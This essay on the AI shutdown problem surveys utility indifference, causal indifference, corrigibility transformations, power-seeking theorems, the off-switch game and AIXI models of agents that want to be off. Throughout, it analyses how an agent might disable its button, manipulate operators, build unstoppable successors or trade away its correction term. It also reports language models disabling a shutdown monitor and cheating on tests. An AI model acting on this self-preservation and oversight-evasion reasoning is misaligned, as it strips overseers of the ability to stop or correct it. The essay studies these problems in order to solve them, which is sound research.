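The correction term $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. It also subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

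In the worked example, $f$ is 10 if being off is worth 0 and −90 if being off is worth 100, so a press is worth 10 in total to the agent in both cases. Leaving the button alone is also worth 10, while interfering with it is worth $10 - c$. If the agent wins the lottery, $f$ rises along with the value it expects, so a press and leaving the button alone are still worth the same.

Soares and colleagues prove that once this agent sees the button pressed, it acts exactly as if it had only the shutdown goal, because $f$ adds the same amount to every remaining option (Theorem 3). When choosing its first action, the agent always prefers the one with the higher $v_N$, so it won't give up even a little of its normal goal to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). Before the press, it acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and is certain nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

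That last property makes the agent wasteful. Holtman built a version of the correction term for his factory, and the agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power he showed. But it could interrupt production to double its capacity for petrol cars, and it did so in step 6, just before the button was pressed. It never used the new equipment, although it could predict exactly when the press would happen.

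Theorem 4 also covers only interference that would leave the agent worse off. Holtman gave his corrected agent one action that pressed the button and another that disabled it. The agent took neither if doing so lowered production by even 1%. If production stayed the same, it was indifferent between pressing, disabling and doing nothing, and if production rose by 1%, it would press or disable the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a similar weakness in a simple form of utility indifference. If avoiding the button would leave the agent slightly worse off, it lets people shut it down, but if it can put the button's hardware to better use, it bypasses the button.

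Utility indifference therefore reduces the need for physical security but doesn't replace it. A barrier only has to make tampering slightly worse for the agent than not tampering, whereas a plain switch in the worked example needs a barrier that lowers the agent's utility by at least 4. Holtman suggests a program that runs the normal goal only while it receives signed permission messages from an operations centre. People press the button by stopping the messages, and an agent that wanted to prevent this would have to steal the centre's private key or break the encryption.

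### Shutting down after bad news

Soares and colleagues found a stranger problem, which they illustrate with a coin toss. The agent gets a payoff of 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of $U_N$ given no press is 10. The correction term gives the agent the same 10 if the arm presses the button. Building the arm therefore has twice the expected utility of watching, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

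When the button is pressed, the agent receives a value equal to the average across the cases in which nobody presses it. By arranging a press in every bad case, the agent removes those cases from the average and raises the value it receives for a press. The less likely its favourite outcome is, the riskier the gambles it will take. Given a choice between a sure 10 and a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000, it takes the gamble and arranges to be shut down if it loses.

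An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to destructive action whenever it gets bad news, so that people will shut it down. For the same reason, it has a motive to prevent presses that would follow good news. For example, if its programmers would be alarmed by something that $U_N$ counts as a great success, the agent has a reason to change how they would react. The correction term was supposed to stop the agent from causing or preventing presses, but it still has reasons to do both.

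### Why successors stay unstoppable

The correction term also directly makes the agent unwilling to give up any value under the normal goal to keep its successors stoppable, as the construction machinery example showed. Suppose ordinary control software is worth 10 under the normal goal, and software that halts the machines after a press is worth 9.99 because it takes slightly longer to write. If someone presses the button, machines that keep running score −1,000,000 under $U_S$, and machines that halt score 0.

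With the ordinary software, $f$ is 10 + 1,000,000, so a press gives the agent −1,000,000 + 1,000,010 = 10. With the stoppable software, a press gives it 0 + 9.99 = 9.99, so the agent writes the ordinary software. More generally, any gain under the normal goal outweighs any loss under the shutdown goal (Theorem 6). Raising the penalty for unstoppable machines doesn't help, because $f$ adds the full penalty back.

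Holtman added a second correction to deal with this. It subtracts 10,000 from the agent's reward in any situation from which an agent with only the after-press goal couldn't reach a minimum score. In one simulation, a fault would disable the equipment for building electric cars at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3. The agent gave up the car only with the second correction. The correction also stopped the agent from building a second petrol-car line that ignored stop signals.

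The after-press goal counts finished cars, so the agent still has no reason to ensure that a line building only petrol engines can be stopped. Holtman hopes that agents will usually want control over their subagents anyway, to give them new tasks.

He also tried shrinking the original correction term to nine-tenths of its size, so that the agent's choices before the press reflect some concern for what happens after it. The agent then avoided the unstoppable line but began to lobby a little again. Soares and colleagues had identified this tension. An agent that acts exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser before the press can't also spend resources on what happens after it.

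A large enough reward can lead the agent to delete the correction term. In another simulation, a magical cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman warns against making the penalty much larger, because the agent might then devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to tamper with its goals.

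### Later repairs and their costs

Several fixes make the agent's reward depend on something it can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use the example of a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to people wearing them. If it earns a reward for each sale, it gives everyone a wristband. The organisers could instead base the reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. The robot can't change that, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. But a shutdown button that worked this way would respond to what people would have done in an imagined case, and people need one that responds when they actually press it.

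Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a repair called causal indifference, which keeps the real button. Before the press, the agent scores each plan in two imagined cases. In one, some outside force keeps the button up, and in the other, an outside force pushes it down. The agent maximises

$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + E[U_S \mid do(\text{press})],$$

where $do$ marks an event imposed from outside. Nothing the agent does can change how much weight each case gets.

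This fixes both failures of utility indifference. The coin is equally likely to land heads or tails when an outside force holds the button up, so the arm no longer raises the agent's score. No correction term cancels the penalty for unstoppable machinery, so the penalty now counts in full and the agent writes the stoppable software.

Causal indifference still doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people informed. If misleading the operator serves its normal goal for some other reason, the agent may do so and then obey the instructions that the misled operator gives.

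The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes two further problems, using an imaginary three-sided die. One very unlikely side jams the button, an equally unlikely side pushes it down, and the third, which almost always comes up, does nothing. The agent cares only about the two unlikely cases, in which pushing the button makes no difference. It therefore has no reason to interfere with the button, but it will make terrible bets, such as betting at slightly better than even odds that the button will stay up when someone pushes it.

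The other drawback is more serious. If the button jams, people who have tried to press it may turn to other methods, such as bombs. These would interfere with the agent's normal goal, so while it leaves the button alone, it has a reason to undermine those methods, for example by manipulating people beforehand into not resisting.

Carey and Everitt propose restricting the agent to plans under which it obeys shutdown requests, shutting it down at any point does no harm on balance, and people are well enough informed to request shutdown whenever they should. The agent then pursues its task as well as those conditions allow. Carey and Everitt prove that this works if any such plan exists. But deciding when people "should" request shutdown requires knowing what they value. Builders who could write those values down exactly could give them to the agent as its goal and would have much less need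 for the button.

The most recent of these repairs, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), first gives the agent a way to refuse without penalty. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any shutdown request or other change to its goal. The builders then reward it for what its action would have been worth if it had rejected the request, and add a small bonus if it accepts.

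In the worked example with $s = 0$ and $c = 1$, going straight to work and rejecting any request is worth 10 under the original goal. Disabling the button first is worth 9, and going straight to work and accepting is worth 6. Under the new goal, going straight to work is worth 10 whether the agent accepts or rejects, plus a bonus of, say, 0.1 for accepting. Disabling the button first is worth at most 9.1, so the best choice is to go straight to work and accept.

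Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance before a request arrives, and extends the method to agents that the first agent creates. The agent has to be myopic, caring only about its immediate reward, which the builders calculate from predictions of long-run value under the original goal. As with utility indifference, blocking requests must reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. For the extension, the builders also need a list of actions that create agents that resist correction, so that they can penalise those actions. Hudson assumes this list is available and suggests approximating it in the short term with actions that train a neural network on a goal without the transformation.

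Hudson also tried describing the transformed goal to three language models in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed one. They cheated about 90% of the time in both cases, as expected, since the method changes only how an agent treats shutdown. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when someone describes it to them. Hudson tested training agents on the transformed goal in small simulated gridworlds, where it also worked.

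*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks several safety goals strictly above the task, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety or lead the agent to disable its button. The exact guarantee covers a single step. Strict ranking also raises a concern that Soares and colleagues had about protecting shutdown "at all costs": an agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Whether this happens depends on how the builders define the safety goals.

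### Where the calculation could mislead

All these results depend on probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true ones, and they note that if its estimates are wrong, the builders have to calculate the correction from the agent's estimates. Suppose the builders correctly estimate that finishing the task is worth 10 and set $s$ to 10, but the agent expects 12. Leaving the button alone is then worth 11.2 to the agent, so it will disable the button if the utility lost in doing so is less than 0.8.

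The worked example also assumes that the value of carrying on stays the same when people ask the agent to stop. Thorstad objects that a request is evidence about that value. Suppose the agent values being off at 5, so it would normally give up 1 to disable its button. After an urgent request, it believes that carrying on has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster worth −20. Carrying on is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so the agent would rather be off. Models of agents that are uncertain about their own goals rely on the same effect.

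The objection is good for agents whose goals count the feared disaster as bad. But a paperclip maximiser that learns its operators fear for their lives has no reason to expect fewer paperclips. Thorstad replies that anyone who bases an argument on such an agent has to argue separately that real systems will care so little about people. He is right that the 2015 theorems don't supply this argument, since they show what follows if an agent's utilities differ between the two cases, not which utilities a real system would have.

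Soares and colleagues assume that shutdown has already been defined, an assumption they call unrealistic. In Holtman's example, the agent has started and funded a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. After the button is pressed, the agent can stop funding the club, but it's not obvious that it should disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. Carey and Everitt point out that an obedient agent can also avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that well-informed people never want to press the button. They therefore require that shutting the agent down does no harm.

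The thresholds apply only to an agent that always maximises expected utility. A system that acts partly from habit, or whose preferences shift with the wording of its instructions, might leave its button alone at values of $s$ where a maximiser would disable it, or the other way round. Soares and colleagues suspected that a full solution might mean giving up utility maximisation. Some later proposals give up part of it by training agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and later.

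## Theorems on how many motivations lead an agent to remove its switch

The calculations about buttons began with an agent whose utilities we chose. Alignment theorists often make the broader claim that an agent with an arbitrary goal has a reason to remove its switch. This is false if "arbitrary" means any goal at all, because an agent could have the goal of being off. If it means a goal picked without shutdown in mind, the claim is about how common goals that give an agent such a reason are, and assessing it requires a way to count goals.

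Stephen Omohundro argued for an early version of the claim in 2008, using microeconomic theory. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it, any efficient system with a goal will try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom's 2012 paper turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so we can't assume that a very capable agent will have goals we like.

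Bostrom argues that because surviving would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably try to survive. The philosophers Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, object to this inference. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to pursue it, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Thorstad could use more money too, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent could likewise be better off without its switch and still leave the switch alone.

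### What "most reward functions" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced the informal claim with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes an action that moves it to another state, possibly at random. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how patient the agent is, since a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that maximizes discounted reward.

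The model has no operator and no button. Being off is a *terminal state*, one that the agent can't leave whatever it does.

The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, which might be a single state it stays in forever or a cycle of several. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any particular state, most reward functions make it better to end up somewhere else. An agent can pass through most states on its way to somewhere better, but it can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down at all.

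"Most" has a technical meaning here. Take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. Turner and colleagues call this list the function's *orbit*. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as oppose it:

$$\#\{\text{members for which staying on is best}\} \;\ge\; \#\{\text{members for which being off is best}\}.$$

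If the agent has at least two other states it could stay in forever, some orbits have a strict majority for staying on.

The proof assumes a symmetry in which swapping states in pairs turns every option in a small set into an option in a larger set. The larger set then contains a copy of the smaller one, and the agent's best option is in the larger set for at least half of each orbit (leaving out ties). This condition can be hard to meet in general, because the two parts of the world have to match, but it is easy for shutdown, because the small set contains only the off state, and we can swap that with any other state where the agent could stay.

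### Ten places to end up

Suppose an agent can go to any of ten states and must then stay there. In one state it is off, and in the other nine it keeps doing something, such as making coffee, counting sand or calculating pi. We write ten different numbers on cards and deal one card to each state as its reward.

There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to deal the cards. The off state gets the highest card in 9! = 362,880 of them, so being off is best for one goal in ten.

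This is because, when the off state has the highest card in a deal, swapping that card with another state's card makes that other state the best. There are nine other states to swap with, so each deal that favours being off can be turned into nine that favour staying on.

Compared with any one alternative, the off state is better for half of these goals. It is usually not the best option overall because there are nine alternatives, and with 99 it would be best for only one goal in a hundred. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a position in the video game Pac-Man, where the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of different endings by going another way. Staying alive is therefore best for most ways of assigning rewards, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

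The result also depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the nine other states lie beyond a hallway, and the agent cares only about its next step. It compares being off with being in the hallway, and being off is better for half of its possible goals. Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result for agents that care only about the long run, and leave agents that are almost as patient to future work.

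### Ninety-one ways to be off

The count also depends on how many states the model uses to represent being on and being off. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions lead the agent to enter it.

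We can do the same thing with the ten states. Suppose the agent can choose which of 91 pictures its screen freezes on when it shuts down. The agent is now off in 91 of 100 states, and being off is best for 91 goals in 100. Yet nobody would think the pictures had made the agent safer.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, builders have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, we can't infer much about what it will do from the number of states. A defender of the theorem could reply that most goals worth giving an agent depend on the difference between coffee and paperclips but not on the difference between two frozen pictures. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about which goals agents have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such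 an assumption.

Gallow gets a different answer by drawing an agent's desires at random over complete ways the world could go, so the agent may care about anything, including whether it is on. Such desires are equally likely to favour either option in a single choice between two, including a choice between being off and one fixed way of staying on. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that a random agent will protect its own survival.

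He does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, which agrees with the card example. An agent that can stay on and then pick from nine options compares being off with the best of the nine, and again prefers being off one time in ten. But a bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards surviving. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise returns it to the same choice. Roulette offers more choices later, so a random agent will probably play.

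In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a conclusion closer to Bostrom's. He models an agent's situation as a decision tree and its goal as a random utility function over the final outcomes. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so its options shrink to one. If the agent could get the same result by surviving and doing nothing, surviving can only add to its options. When the added options extend its influence over outcomes in every direction, an agent that cares which outcome occurs is almost certain to prefer survival.

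Tarsney admits that this requires some idealisation. Doing nothing while switched on is much the same as being off for a paperclip maximiser, but quite different for an agent that wants to be off. The probability that a random agent prefers to stay on can therefore be 50%, 90% or close to 100%, depending on which differences between outcomes the agent can care about in the model.

### From possible goals to trained ones

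Nobody builds an agent by picking its goal at random. Thorstad argues that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging the values its goal assigns to outcomes, because the agent acts on the goal it has. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements in which he does something terrible, but doesn't make him more likely to do it. Similarly, an agent that learned to accept shutdown wasn't necessarily lucky to do so.

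Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some reward functions in an orbit are more likely than others, but that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful ways of seeking power. On this view, we should start from the count if we know nothing about an agent's goal, and revise it as we learn more.

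Krakovna and Kramar tried to account for training in the theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training determines how an agent values the situations it has met, but not how it values others. The agent then meets a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to other states it has never seen. Suppose one goal consistent with its training makes it shut down. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for an unseen state that the agent can keep returning to, the new goal fits the training equally well, and a patient enough agent with that goal stays on. The more such states there are, the more of the goals that fit its training keep the agent running.

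The argument's weak point is the step from goals that fit the training to goals that training is likely to produce. Thorstad points out that the argument treats all the fitting goals as equally likely, as if agents learned nothing from training about situations they hadn't met. You have probably never come across an unattended albino snake, but you have learned enough about theft and snakes to leave one alone. Modern AI systems generalise the same way, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

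This is a good objection to treating the goals as equally likely, but it leaves open what an agent will generalise about shutdown. An agent might learn to respect people's requests and apply that to a request to stop, or it might learn to finish its tasks whatever gets in the way and treat shutdown as an obstacle. Thorstad accepts that training may currently include too little experience of shutdown requests.

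### Wanting to stay on and paying for it

An agent that prefers to stay on may still not think it worth removing the switch. To estimate how much staying on is worth, suppose the ten rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reward for being off then averages 0.5, and the best of the other nine averages 0.9. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power similarly, as how well it could do from its current position, averaged over possible goals.

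Let $M$ be the reward for the agent's best way of staying on and $X$ its reward for being off. Someone will press the switch with probability $p$, and removing it costs $c$. As in the earlier calculation, the agent removes it when

$$M - X > \frac{c}{p}.$$

Let $x = c/p$, where $c$ is what the agent loses by removing the switch and $p$ is the chance of a press. The share of random goals that meet this condition is $0.9 - x + x^{10}/10$ for $x$ up to 1, and zero above that. If the agent loses nothing by removing the switch, 90% of goals favour removal. If it loses 0.1, the share is 65% when the chance of a press is 0.4, 40% when it is 0.2, and zero when it is 0.1. In all these cases, the agents face the same ten states and 90% of them would rather stay on.

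*The Veto Variable* (2026), which is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis, concedes that knowing the direction of an agent's preference but not its size tells us what the agent has an incentive to do, but isn't enough to predict what it will do. Tarsney goes slightly further, concluding that if surviving extends an agent's influence in every direction, the agent will accept some risk of a worse outcome to survive, though that risk may be very small.

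A common reply is that removing its switch would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are minor is already assuming something about its desires. This objection is only partly convincing, because greater ability does reduce the time and effort that sabotage takes. But it doesn't reduce drawbacks that come from the agent's other values, such as a dislike of deceiving people.

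Thorstad makes the related point that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. Whether it serves the whole set depends on what the goals are and how the agent weighs them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments first need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

People may also switch an agent off to change its goals. Gallow finds that random agents are biased towards keeping their present desires in many simple decisions, because an agent with new desires may make choices that are worse by the standard of its present desires. He thinks such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down for retraining. Southan, Ward and Semler disagree with the assumption behind this, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve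 its goals.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

Some agents have a reason to keep a switch even though they place no value on being off. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, describes a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that person values. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

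Suppose the robot thinks that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 4.$$

If the person knows what the plan is worth and always decides correctly, they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so deferring is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7.$$

The robot therefore prefers to defer, and would give up any amount under 3 to keep its switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

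The robot wants to keep the switch when a sensible person controls it, because the person's decision gives it information about whether its plan is good. Suppose instead that lightning would switch the robot off three times in ten while it waited, whether or not its plan was good. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the robot would rather act immediately, and the switch would be worth disabling.

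This switch is still an external inhibition, because the robot's utility function gives no value to the switch or to being off. The original argument assumed that such a mechanism can only hinder the agent, which is false when pressing the switch gives the agent information useful for its goal.

### When the uncertain agent stops deferring

Whether the robot defers depends on how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot believes with probability $q$ that its plan is worth +10 (and otherwise −10), and that the person makes the right decision with probability $r$ in either case. Acting is worth $10(2q - 1)$ and deferring is worth $10(q + r - 1)$. If the robot thinks its plan is more likely good than bad, it therefore defers only when the person's probability of deciding correctly is higher than the robot's confidence in the plan ($r > q$).

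| Robot's confidence in its plan | Act immediately | Defer to someone who is always right | Defer to someone who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 85% | 7 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by asking even a perfect person, and loses 1 on average by asking someone who is wrong one time in ten. *The Off-Switch Game* shows more generally that deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of the person's preferences only if the person is perfectly rational. Sometimes we would want the robot to override people. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

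Later papers relax the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five summary statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also assumes a fallible person, and finds that an AI system will refrain from disabling its switch only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

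Even when the person is rational, it can be best for both sides if the AI sometimes acts without asking, when neither has all the facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an AI has some code for deleting files that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The person knows which version the computer is running, and the AI knows which version the code suits.

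Deference also fades as the robot learns. A robot that goes from 70% to 95% confident after watching people for a year will stop deferring to someone who is right 90% of the time. That is fine if its confidence is justified. But if the builders gave it a mistaken picture of what people value, it may become confident in a bad plan and disable its switch when people need to use it.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why even an uncertain agent might not defer, one of which is that it might not value learning. The case for deferring resembles a classic theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Free information can have negative value for agents that choose in other ways.

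One of Gallow's examples, which he uses for another purpose, shows how an agent can be willing to give up paperclips to avoid learning something. The agent will later have the chance to hand over one paperclip. A flawless predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it will hand one over, and nothing if it won't. The agent picks whichever action it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If it finds out what the predictor did, handing over a paperclip can only leave it with fewer, so it refuses. The predictor foresaw this and gave it nothing. If the agent doesn't find out, it hands over the paperclip, so the predictor has given it 100. It will therefore give up 90 paperclips to avoid finding out, because this leaves it with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 instead of none.

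Neth's other reason is that a value-learning agent might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. For example, someone may press the button because of a company policy or a misunderstanding. If the 70%-confident robot thinks that presses match the person's real preferences only 60% of the time, deferring is worth 3 and acting is worth 4. Builders therefore need the robot to stay uncertain about people's preferences and to keep trusting the button as evidence of them as it learns.

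### Why indifference to shutdown is hard to build

Thornley looks for an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone because it has no preference about how long it runs. His three theorems show why this is difficult. According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers one state of the button will try to bring that state about. The theorem assumes that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices, that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

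Thorstad rejects the last assumption for agents that care about people's wishes. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running and still dislike defying a request to stop. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad replies that builders need to train this dislike only if the agent is otherwise inclined to resist shutdown.

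Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. The same difficulty arises when shutdown has a fixed value, because a coffee robot that is indifferent between shutting down and making three cups will prefer making four cups to shutting down.

The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will give up something now to control whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will give up more. Suppose that by disabling the button, an agent loses 1 unit of value today but avoids losing 4 units ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, avoiding that later loss is worth 4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 units today, so the agent disables the button. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth about 0.4 units, so the agent leaves the button alone. Builders usually want patient agents, because most valuable projects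 take time.

### Comparing only lives of equal length

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, a slight improvement to one option would make it prefer that option. But someone torn between a career in law and one in music may remain torn when the law firm offers an extra hundred dollars a year. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*. With such gaps, the coffee robot could prefer four cups to three and still have no preference between either of them and shutting down. A single utility number for each outcome can't represent these preferences, so the robot would not be a standard utility maximiser.

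Thornley's proposal uses gaps of this kind. As Thorstad describes it, the agent has a preference between two possible histories only if they are equally long. It prefers a productive day to an idle day and a productive hour to an idle hour, but has no preference between an hour and a day.

Suppose the coffee robot makes 10 cups if it runs all day and 3 if someone presses its button mid-morning, which has a probability of 0.4. Disabling the button takes as long as making one cup. An ordinary maximiser expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 cups if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length, and at either length it makes more coffee by leaving the button alone. It makes 10 cups instead of 9 if it runs all day, and 3 instead of 2 if someone stops it mid-morning despite the time it spent on the button.

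Researchers have tried training agents to behave like this, using two measures. Usefulness is how much the agent achieves as a fraction of the most it could achieve in a run of that length. Neutrality is how evenly it spreads its choices over the available lengths:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l).$$

With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and an agent that picks the longer one 90% of the time scores about 0.47.

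Thorstad's main complaint is that neutral agents perform worse. In one small grid, an agent's run lasts two steps unless it presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to reach more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be richer if they hadn't paid. This ignores that paying affects whether they go to jail.

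The loss matters less if people decide how long the system runs, since an agent that nobody stops can still do a full day's work. It matters more if the agent has to keep itself running. For example, a neutral delivery robot has no reason to spend time recharging if a flat battery counts as the end of a run.

The proposal also has a gap like the one in utility indifference. The agent leaves its button alone because interfering wastes time or resources. If interfering wastes neither, the agent has no preference and might do it, and if it can use the button's parts to make better coffee, it has a reason to take them. The rule also covers only how long this agent runs, so it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to make its successors easy to stop.

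### Which premises carry the argument

The general theorems mostly support the premise that being off would serve the agent's goal worse than staying on. They support it best for a patient agent that cares a lot about which of many things it does while it is on, and little about being off for its own sake. Many useful goals fit this description, including those of the paperclip maximiser and the coffee robot. Counting goals cannot support the premise that removing the switch would set the agent back less than leaving it alone, because that depends on how likely someone is to press the switch, how hard it is to interfere with, and what else the agent values.

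The argument also relies on two unstated assumptions beyond its four premises: that pressing the switch doesn't change the agent's mind about whether it is good to keep running, and that the agent is willing to trade off a longer run against a shorter one. The uncertain robot violates the first assumption, and Thornley's agent violates the second. Both can leave an external switch in place without wanting to be shut down, at least while the robot trusts the person who controls it and interfering with the switch has some downside for Thornley's agent.

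The argument doesn't apply to some other goals, for simpler reasons. An agent that has finished a limited task may have nothing left to gain by running, and one that cares enough about people's requests may object to removing its switch even if doing so would otherwise be worthwhile. A goal of being off is the clearest exception, because it makes the central premise false no matter how capable the agent is or how easily it could remove its switch.

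## Models of an agent that wants to be shut down

The small literature on agents whose goal is to be off begins with *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which proves a result about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study how an agent with unlimited computing power would behave.

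### Rewards shifted below zero

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It has no built-in model of its environment, so it considers every program that could be producing these observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can pick them all out in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and do nothing more:

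$$P(\text{death at this step}) = 1 - \sum_{e} P(e \mid \text{history and action}).$$

If the agent expects one observation with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.3, and no others, its estimated chance of death is 0.2.

An agent that maximises total reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state with a reward of 0 forever (Theorem 5). The designer doesn't have to program in the zero, because a dead agent collects no more rewards and its total stays the same.

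Suppose the agent can either shut down now or run for ten more steps. If it gets +1 per step, running is worth 10 and being off is worth 0, so it stays on. If we subtract 2 from every reward, it gets −1 per step, so running is worth −10. Being off is still worth 0, so the agent shuts down. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided it has something worthwhile to do instead (Theorem 7). If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can (Theorem 8).

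Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change which option an agent prefers, because every option gains or loses equally. Subtracting 2 changes the preference in this model because the value of being off stays at zero. If being off instead had a reward of 0 per step and we subtracted 2 from that as well, ten steps of being off would be worth −20, and the agent would still prefer ten steps of running, which would be worth −10.

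AIXI also can learn about death only from steps it survives. Suppose an agent initially gives equal probability to a world where every step carries a 10% risk of death and a world with no risk. After it survives 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%. Its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%, even though the risk is still 10% if it is in the dangerous world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate eventually falls to zero for the actions it takes, although it may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

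An unreliable shutdown button could cause trouble for an agent that wants to be off. Each failed press makes the agent less confident in the button, and it can never learn from a successful press because that press shuts it off. After enough failures, it may look for another way to shut itself down.

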